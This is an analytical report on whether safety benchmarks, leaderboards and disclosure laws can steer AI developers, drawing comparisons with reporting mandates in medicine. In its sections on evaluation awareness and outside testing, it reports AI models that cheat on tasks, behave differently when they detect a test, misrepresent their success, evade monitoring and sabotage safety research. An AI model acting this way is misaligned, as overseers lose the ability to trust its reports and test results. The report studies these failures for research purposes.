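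### Leaderboards for safe answers

Leaderboard organizers don't need a developer's cooperation if they can use the model themselves. Stanford researchers launched HELM Safety in November 2024, and they pick the models and run the tests, so a company can't stay off the list by declining to submit. Each model's score is its average on five tests, which cover social bias, dangerous advice, harmful requests and hostile conversations. One of the tests also checks that the model doesn't refuse harmless questions.

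Scores have risen since HELM Safety launched, but mainly among weaker models. In Stanford HAI's figures, the median rose from 0.89 for models released in 2024 to 0.93 for those from 2025, and the lowest score rose from 0.63 to 0.84. The highest score was 0.98 in both years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released five months before HELM Safety launched, scored 0.98. The best developers therefore didn't need the ranking to get a high score, and they have almost no room to compete on it.

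Few companies seem to use HELM's tests to advertise a launch. Stanford HAI's list of responsible-AI benchmarks included two of HELM Safety's five tests, BBQ and HarmBench, and at most two of the seven developers reported a result on either. There is no comparable count of developers that reported the overall HELM Safety score.

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation. Developers can practice on 12,000 public prompts, but the official test uses another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private, according to its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. A group of AI models judges which answers break the rules, and the share that do determines a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent".

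MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the grades are mostly relative to two reference models. A model graded "Good" is therefore roughly as safe as the reference models, and the same share of bad answers could earn a better grade if the reference models were worse. Several models share each of the high grades, so a developer has little reason to improve a model once it is graded "Very Good". But broad grades also prevent companies from presenting a difference of half a percentage point as important.

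Whether AILuminate has improved models is unknown, because the grades in the 2026 AI Index are for systems from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi 4, and there are no later models to compare them with. MLCommons has also drafted a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and nearly every model did worse under attack. The draft results identify the models only by number, which may make companies more willing to take part but also means the results can't win them customers or damage their reputations.

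### A hallucination score that counts

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a measure of hallucination based on 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and programming. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines the other 36 has a rate of 4 out of 40, or 10%.

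The company tests models itself, and it soon added the results to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. VentureBeat reported that in version 4, accuracy on these questions and the hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%. In version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

The current weights make guessing more attractive than those in version 4 did. Suppose the model in the example guesses on one of the questions it had declined. A correct guess now adds about 0.09 points to its overall score and a wrong one subtracts 0.125, so guessing raises its expected score if the chance of being right is above 59%. Under version 4, the chance had to be above 77%. Both versions discourage guessing more than a ranking by accuracy alone, where guessing never lowers the score.

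The hallucination rate can matter even with a weight of 5%, because models differ so much on it. Cutting the rate from 88% to 4% would add 4.2 points to the overall score. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis headlined the model's lead of nearly five points over every other company's best model. A developer competing for first place therefore has a reason to work on hallucination.

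The best rates have improved quickly. At the launch in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). In an Artificial Analysis ranking from earlier in 2026, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest, at 17%. By autumn, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, though this isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. A model can also get a very low rate by hardly answering anything, which probably explains the 1% that Artificial Analysis lists for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

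If the ranking drove this improvement, one would expect most of the leading companies to improve soon after it appeared. The early results were mixed. This table compares the hallucination rates that VentureBeat reported with those in the 2026 AI Index:

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 58% | Claude Opus 4.6, 61% |
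| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 51% | GPT-5.4, 89% |

OpenAI's rate rose even though it had published research by Kalai's team that blamed hallucination on "scoreboards" that reward lucky guesses. Some of these tests also used different settings for how long a model reasons, so small changes mean little. A few months may also be too short for a new ranking to affect training.

Google's improvement fits the idea that a ranking can change what developers work on, but Google also had other reasons to reduce invented answers, since customers dislike them and its search engine uses its models. No developer seems to have said publicly that it changed its training because of the Artificial Analysis ranking, and there is no well-known case for HELM Safety or AILuminate either. Companies rarely explain such decisions, so their silence is only weak evidence that the rankings had no effect. Still, no safety ranking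 has a known effect comparable to that of the DAWNBench race, which led to a training method that a major lab adopted.

Another leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, measures how often models add false information when they summarize news articles. It provides a rough check on whether hallucination was declining everywhere. Rates among its leading models ranged from 1.3% to 2.9% in one year's AI Index and from 1.8% to 5.4% in the next. Stanford HAI cautions that the two lists contain different models. Still, the sharp improvement on the questions that count toward a famous ranking doesn't seem to have carried over to summarization.

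### Three ways to add safety to a ranking

A leaderboard's operators can refuse to list models without safety results, show safety in a separate column or make it part of the main score. In an invented example with three models, Atlas scores 92 for capability and would score 40 for safety if anyone tested it, but its developer hasn't published a safety result. Birch scores 88 for capability and 60 for safety, and Cedar scores 84 and 90.

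| Design | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | Atlas | Birch | Cedar |
| Separate safety column | Atlas | Birch | Cedar |
| No listing without a safety result | Birch | Cedar | None |
| The same rule, after Atlas reports its 40 | Atlas | Birch | Cedar |
| Safety counts for 5% of the score | Atlas | Birch | Cedar |
| Safety counts for 20% of the score | Cedar | Birch | Atlas |

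Refusing to list Atlas gives its developer a strong reason to publish a safety result but no reason to improve it. Once the developer reports the score of 40, Atlas returns to first place. This rule is most useful for facts that only the developer knows, such as which safeguards it tried. If the organizers can run the safety test themselves, they don't need to exclude anyone. They could also set a minimum score, and a minimum of 70 would leave only Cedar on the list.

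A separate column for safety results doesn't change a leaderboard's ranking, so it works only if readers care about it. A hospital choosing a model might prefer Cedar because of it, but the developer of Atlas can still announce that it has the top model, and most people who hear this will never see the column.

Including safety in a leaderboard's score changes which model ranks first only if safety has enough weight. Cedar scores 50 points higher than Atlas on safety and eight points lower on capability, so it overtakes Atlas when safety counts for more than about 14% of the score. Atlas's developer then has a reason to spend money on safety that it could have spent on capability, but also a reason to look for a leaderboard that ranks Atlas first.

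Artificial Analysis has also adopted a variant that doesn't give safety an overall weight. In one of its tests, an AI agent does office work in simulated business software and gets no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail, meaning something it was supposed to leave intact. In a separate test of legal work, which doesn't count toward the main index, a document with a serious hallucination gets zero even if it meets every other criterion. This approach suits mistakes that happen during ordinary work, but it is hard to apply to dangers too rare to come up in the tasks.

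### Reporting duties in law

Developers can ignore conferences and leaderboards more easily than the law in markets where they sell. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. That summer, the EU also published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models write a plan for managing severe risks and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators may therefore learn much more than rival researchers, which limits any competition between companies over the results.

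California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts more weight on public disclosure. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These companies have to publish a safety framework. With each new model of this size, they also have to summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks publicly and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

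The evidence on compliance is still thin. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. But more open companies were probably also more willing to sign. The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, which was too early to show any effect of the California law and only months after the EU code appeared.

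In Reuel's data, the average detail in developers' reports rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, when the EU duties began. The rise may not be due to the law, because the later figure covers only 11 models and the average had been just as high in early 2024. The study's topics also differ from the catastrophic risks that the EU's safety chapter and SB 53 focus on. A better test would compare safety reports by the same companies before and after the duties began, and include developers that the laws don't cover.

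Voluntary rankings may have helped bring about some of these duties. Wan's team reports that policymakers drew on the first Transparency Index for the AI Act's requirements on general-purpose models. If so, lawmakers can turn a reporting norm into a duty for companies that ignored it at first. Even then, a company can obey a disclosure law by describing its risks accurately, without changing its research plans. SB 53's main duties also don't apply to universities and small companies, so the law and a conference rule would bind largely different groups of researchers.

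## Can reported safety scores be trusted as a target?

A law, a leaderboard or a conference can make developers report a safety score, but this requirement directs effort toward safety only if making models safer is the main way to raise the score. Many published scores don't meet that condition. Some rise whenever models become more capable, and developers can improve others by choosing which tests to report or by training on similar questions. A few measure something distinct from capability, but none is reliable enough to be the only target.

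### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The team included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had earlier designed the X-Risk Sheet.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

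capability score = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>12</sub>z<sub>12</sub>

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 71% of the variation among the models, because models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

Finally, Ren's team ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team treated anything below 40% as low. In this selection of results, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

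| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
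| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

If a conference rewarded high TruthfulQA scores, authors could earn the reward by building a more capable model. The score had an 83% correlation with training compute, so a lab could expect a better result from a larger training run without doing any safety work. The rule would then reward capabilities research, which it was supposed to draw people away from.

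A strongly negative correlation between capability and safety scores causes a different problem. The weakest models do best on WMDP, so an author could get a good score by releasing a small model that knows little biology. But a lab that wants a capable model can't do this and has to find a way to suppress the dangerous knowledge.

What a benchmark measures can depend on its formula. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better, because the score also rewards accuracy. Ren's team found that Brier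 scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% could plausibly reflect a true correlation anywhere from about −10% to 65%. Newer models also tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so that training could explain some of the correlation between capability and safety scores. It can't fully explain the result for TruthfulQA, because the correlation was still 70% among base models, which developers haven't yet trained to chat. Ren's team concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks mostly track capability, but that share depends on which tests they counted as safety benchmarks. For example, they included the science test GPQA because its creators meant it for experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, though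 few people would call a GPQA score a safety score.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If every model scores between 90 and 92 and the more capable ones always score higher, the correlation is 100%, but an author can gain at most two points by building a more capable model. A reader raised this objection in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, and argued for measuring how much a safety score rises with capability. One of the researchers replied that they used correlations mainly to have a standard measure across benchmarks.

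### When a capability gain is a safety gain

A model that stops recommending the wrong drug dose is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it learned more medicine. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models cause fewer accidents, but argue that safety researchers can contribute more by working on problems that don't shrink as models grow. They also point out that greater capability raises other risks, as the WMDP results show, so better scores on some safety tests don't necessarily mean less risk overall.

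This reply is persuasive for a rule meant to redirect research, since such a rule is useful only if it leads to work that wouldn't have happened anyway. It is less persuasive for a rule meant to inform buyers, because a buyer such as a hospital needs to know how often a model gets doses wrong, whatever the reason.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because a test with random scores would have one too. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, therefore checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing agree with each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or barely separated the models. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks for the same concept often didn't. Several kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics and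 bias, agreed more with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. The team cautions that "bias" may cover several different properties, in which case disagreement doesn't mean the tests are bad.

Benchmarks scored by an AI model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Part of a safety score may therefore reflect what AI judges rate highly across subjects.

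*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents and found that 18 models ranked very differently on three of them. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but the worst score for recognizing harmless behavior on R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. AgentHarm's main score measures how much of each harmful task the agent completed, so an incompetent agent can look as safe as one that refuses.

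R-Judge's main score is also easy to game. A program that labels every record "unsafe" gets 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 real models, even though those five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. More encouragingly, Wang's team found that AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, even after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Models therefore seem to differ in how readily they help with harm, not just in capability, although with only 19 models the true correlation could be much weaker.

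### Choosing the tests and training toward them

Authors who can choose what to report can pick the more flattering part of a single benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short stories. In half of the benchmark, the story doesn't contain the answer, so a model should say that it can't tell. In the other half, the story does contain the answer, so the model only has to read carefully. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the first half had a −37% correlation with capability, while scores on the second had a 77% correlation. They criticize Google DeepMind for presenting results from the second half as evidence of safety. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, and it fits better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

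Developers can also choose which version of a model to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, notes that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. If ten equally safe variants have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about three points above their true average. A developer who reports only that score gains about three points without making the model safer.

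Training toward a test can produce a much larger gap. In 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested Qwen3Guard-8B, a model that screens requests for harmful content. The model correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts, the best result of any model in the study, but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. This drop could mean that the model learned the style of the public prompts. But the new prompts also disguised their purpose more carefully, so some of the drop may come from harder questions.

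*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) rewrote the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark to keep it current. The average score of 14 models fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and dropped from fourth place to ninth. A model's rank can therefore depend on which year's prompts the testers use. The drop doesn't prove that anyone trained on the old prompts, because some of the new ones have a preamble that appeals to authority.

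Training toward a test isn't always bad. OpenAI turned failures observed in a long-running agent into new tests, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. Whether such training helps probably depends on how closely the test matches the situations where the model will work. Conference authors rarely have records of agent failures like these, so they would have to rely on public benchmarks.

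### When a benchmark runs out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the top and the differences between their scores are no larger than chance would produce. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks as highly saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from the same data that 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. If safety tests follow a similar pattern, a rule that names a particular benchmark could soon need updating.

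The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimated chance variation. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so they treated a test with 400 questions as if it had 20. If the best of five models scores 98% on such a test and the worst scores 95%, their index is 0.76, which they call high saturation. If they had counted all 400 questions, the index would be below 0.01, or very low saturation. This choice hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting saturated ones.

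Models can score so close to the top of a dangerous-ability test that it no longer shows how dangerous they are. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals could run influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range Anthropic associates with a risk threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. A developer that reports such a score complies with a disclosure rule, but readers still don't know how dangerous the model is.

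### Models that recognize a test

Some models behave differently when given signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and the model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. Opening the instructions with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark lowered the rate to 7%. The same statement lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

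Other evidence is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 openly available models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real, so telling the models they were being tested was not the only thing that reduced compliance.

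In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agents that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose did. The results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would have understood the point in ordinary work.

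Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a few points from every score, because the error can make a score too high or too low, and developers don't always report its size. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimates whether this made the model look better or worse. An earlier Anthropic report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, does indicate a direction for one model, whose misaligned behavior rose moderately when researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with being tested.

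Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it withheld the full results of three scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations because Claude Haiku 4.5 often said that it recognized them as tests. A rule requiring those results would have made Anthropic publish scores it didn't trust.

Problems with energy figures are easier to fix than problems with safety scores. People still disagree about whether to count failed runs, cooling or the manufacture of the chips, but once authors say what they counted, readers can add or remove items.

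### What a rule could require instead

If a conference asked authors to describe hazards, it would reward them for thinking about misuse and being candid about it, but they could comply by copying a standard list of dangers without changing their research. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests making selective disclosure harder by requiring a model's documentation to agree with its usage policy and license. A developer who warns against medical use, for example, would have to include the warning in the license too. This would discourage empty warnings, but it wouldn't improve the model's performance in medicine.

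Listing the safety tests that authors ran and didn't run would reward complete reporting and expose some cherry-picking. Authors would find it harder to hide a bad result, but they could still skip any test that might produce one and mark it "not run". Completeness could also become a target. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing when it shows only good paperwork. Still, the list would take little work to produce and would help reviewers decide what to ask about.

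Outside evaluation rewards models that do well on tests their developers didn't choose. In the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell the test from real use. A developer could still satisfy a requirement for outside evaluation by hiring a lenient evaluator or limiting what the evaluator may examine.

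Even an independent test may measure something other than the model. On AIR-BENCH Live, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores only because filters blocked every prompt before it reached them. The filters protect the public when people use the models with the filters in place, but the scores don't measure how the models would respond without them. A filter that blocked every request, including harmless ones, would also score 1.00.

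Evaluators can avoid artificial tests by studying real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%, and of agents evading monitoring in about another 2%. Most outsiders can't do this for a new model because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private and often only the developer has them.

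Comparing models at equal capability comes closest to what a redirecting rule needs, because it rewards safety gains that greater capability doesn't explain. Suppose that existing models with a capability score of 50 average 60 on a safety test, and that the average rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of capability:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Expected safety at that capability | Difference |
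|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 80 | 86 | 84 | +2 |
| Pine | 60 | 78 | 68 | +10 |

Oak has the higher safety score, but Pine's developers have done more for safety than its capability would predict. But the adjustment creates a new loophole. If Pine's capability fell to 50 while its safety score stayed at 78, its difference would rise to +18. Authors could gain by doing badly on the capability tests, whether by accident or on purpose. They could also gain by training a model to refuse more. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so the comparison would also need to test how often models refuse harmless requests.

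For papers about methods, a simpler approach is Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal to report both safety and capability for the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a norm would last. Early researchers studying whether image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures proposed measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work drifted back to measures that didn't. A compulsory rule might last longer than a habit, but authors could still report only the model on which their method works best.

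## What reporting mandates did in medicine and biology, and how a conference could test one

Journals and regulators in medicine and biology have required extra reporting longer than machine learning conferences have, and researchers have tested one requirement in a randomized trial. A checklist barely changed what authors wrote when nobody verified compliance. Requirements worked better when editors pressed authors to comply or when researchers needed a regulator's approval. None of these studies measured whether researchers moved to different topics, so a machine learning conference would have to run its own experiment to find out.

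### A checklist that nobody checked

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested ARRIVE, a checklist for animal studies, at PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal. The checklist covers details such as how researchers assigned animals to treatments. Between March and June 2015, Hair's team randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. Authors in one group were told by email that their manuscript could not advance until they had completed the checklist and given the page where they covered each item. The other manuscripts went through the usual process.

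The rule was weaker than the email suggested. The journal let manuscripts advance even if their authors ignored two requests. Nobody compared the completed forms with the manuscripts. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the trial.

PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper came from, scored each one on 38 items. No paper in either group satisfied them all. The median paper satisfied 36.8% of the relevant items without the checklist and 39.5% with it. Here are the results for some of the information the assessors looked for:

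| Information in the paper | Usual process | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether researchers assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Which animals they excluded from the analysis | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| How they calculated the number of animals needed | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Whether those measuring the results knew the treatment | 18.8% | 19.2% |

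Only the first of these improvements was statistically significant. Hair's team tested so many items that the trial could reliably detect only rises of about 15 percentage points or more, so the increase for random assignment may also be real. Still, the clearest gain was in facts that authors can add in a sentence after finishing the experiment, as they can with the hardware descriptions that became more common at NeurIPS.

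### What happened at the Nature journals

In May 2013, Nature and its sister journals introduced a compulsory checklist for the life sciences, which authors completed while revising a paper. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 443 articles from these journals with 436 articles on similar topics from other publishers, published before and after the change. The comparison focused on four things a reader needs to know to judge the risk of bias: random assignment, blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals got the treatment), the choice of sample size, and exclusions.

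| Animal studies | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered all four | 0% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Used blinding | 4.0% | 22.8% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Calculated the sample size in advance | 2.0% | 14.8% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Reported excluded animals | 13.9% | 30.7% | 9.8% | 11.6% |

The lack of change elsewhere makes a general trend an unlikely explanation. But Nature authors often complied by admitting that they had not taken a precaution. After the change, 63% of their animal studies addressed blinding in some way, but only 22.8% reported using it. These admissions help readers, but they also show that reporting can improve much more than research practice does. Even the rise in reported blinding may partly come from authors mentioning blinding they had already done, since researchers revising a paper can't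 blind a finished experiment.

Several differences could explain why Nature's checklist did better than PLOS ONE's. Nature's was shorter, and it reached authors when they had a good chance of acceptance and a strong reason to satisfy the editor. The Nature journals also worked with authors to get the form completed. However, the researchers never saw the completed forms and couldn't tell how strictly editors enforced them. Hair and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reporting improves significantly when someone checks compliance during peer review.

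Instructions alone seem to do less. The *Journal of Neurophysiology* updated its instructions to authors in 2016 and 2018 after an audit found poor reporting. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* describes a second audit, of 580 papers from 2019 and 2020, which found that several practices had stayed the same or become worse.

### Heart trials before and after registration

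Medical researchers also have to disclose some things before they have results. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, and the US government asks investigators to name the trial's primary outcome in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry launched in 2000. The primary outcome is the main measure of success, such as the number of heart attacks.

Without that commitment, investigators can measure many outcomes and emphasize the best one. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly beneficial on any single outcome. With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is 1 − 0.975<sup>10</sup>, or about 22%. Outcomes in real trials are usually related, which lowers the figure, but investigators can still get a positive result by choosing the outcome after seeing the results.

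*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

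The study's best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than their main one. If investigators had been free to present those measures as their main result, the share of positive trials might have been about as high as before.

But registration coincides exactly with the publication date, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which made it harder for an additional treatment to show a benefit. The institute also became more closely involved in running trials and may have chosen questions with less predictable answers. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift away from placebos, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used them, but they don't claim that registration caused the decline.

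Registration couldn't have influenced the original plans for 18 of the 25 registered trials, because their funding began before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist. It could still have stopped the investigators from switching outcomes when they wrote up their results.

Other samples suggest that registration doesn't usually push the success rate as low as 8%. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. In *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, 60% of trials that posted an effect estimate or a significance test had significant results. That sample leaves out the many trials that posted neither, which seemed to have significant results much less often. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because Kaplan and Irvin's later group had only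 25 trials and the true rate could be as high as about 26%.

Even if registration caused much of the decline, it changed what investigators could claim about their treatments, not necessarily which treatments they studied. A similar rule for AI safety could require authors to name their safety tests before running them. This would stop them from reporting only the tests with favorable results but leave them free to work on any topic.

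### A law with unused fines

A US law passed in 2007 requires sponsors of many clinical trials to register them and post the results. Under the current rules, sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report results within a year of its primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

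Many sponsors miss the second deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, called compliance poor and not improving, and thought weak enforcement was the likely reason. DeVito and Goldacre later reported that sponsors met the deadline for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials due to report (40.9%). Counting late reports raises the share to 64%, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*. In 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covers.

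The FDA can fine violators up to $14,724 per study per day, a maximum that has risen with inflation, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A year of fines at that rate would total about $5.4 million per study. As of July 2026, the agency's public list, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, named only eight recipients of formal notices and showed no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that two more companies received such letters in October.

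When the FDA does contact a sponsor, the sponsor usually complies. *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) studied 58 of the preliminary warnings that the agency had sent since 2013. Sponsors took a median of three weeks to post results after receiving one, according to CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that four of the first five sponsors to receive a formal notice had fixed the problem by July 2023. One investigator submitted the missing results the day after the FDA posted its notice, according to the University of California, San Francisco.

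These cases have no comparison group, and the FDA may have picked sponsors who were likely to respond. But the sponsors had already missed the deadline, so it is unlikely that so many of them were about to report anyway. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to a much larger group of more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Comparing these recipients with similar sponsors who got no message would better test whether warnings work.

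Compliance was also much better among companies that needed the FDA's approval for a new drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies posted results for all 41 trials that the 2007 law covered, but for only 10 of the 101 that it didn't. Publication bias may have declined too. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six afterwards. Six trials are too few to say much about the size of any improvement.

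An outdated or weakly enforced duty may still be better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' overdue trials had no results in the US registry, and almost none of these trials were legally required to post them there. The universities may have published their findings elsewhere, though, and they differ from the companies that sponsor many US trials.

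Posting results doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) reports at least one discrepancy between the registry and the paper for 74% of the late-stage trials it examined from leading journals. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but a reader can't always tell which version is right.

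### When mandates work

The main differences between these requirements are in who checks, when authors have to respond, and what happens if they don't:

| Requirement | Timing | Who checks | Consequence of ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS ONE checklist | Submission | Nobody | None | One of 38 items clearly improved |
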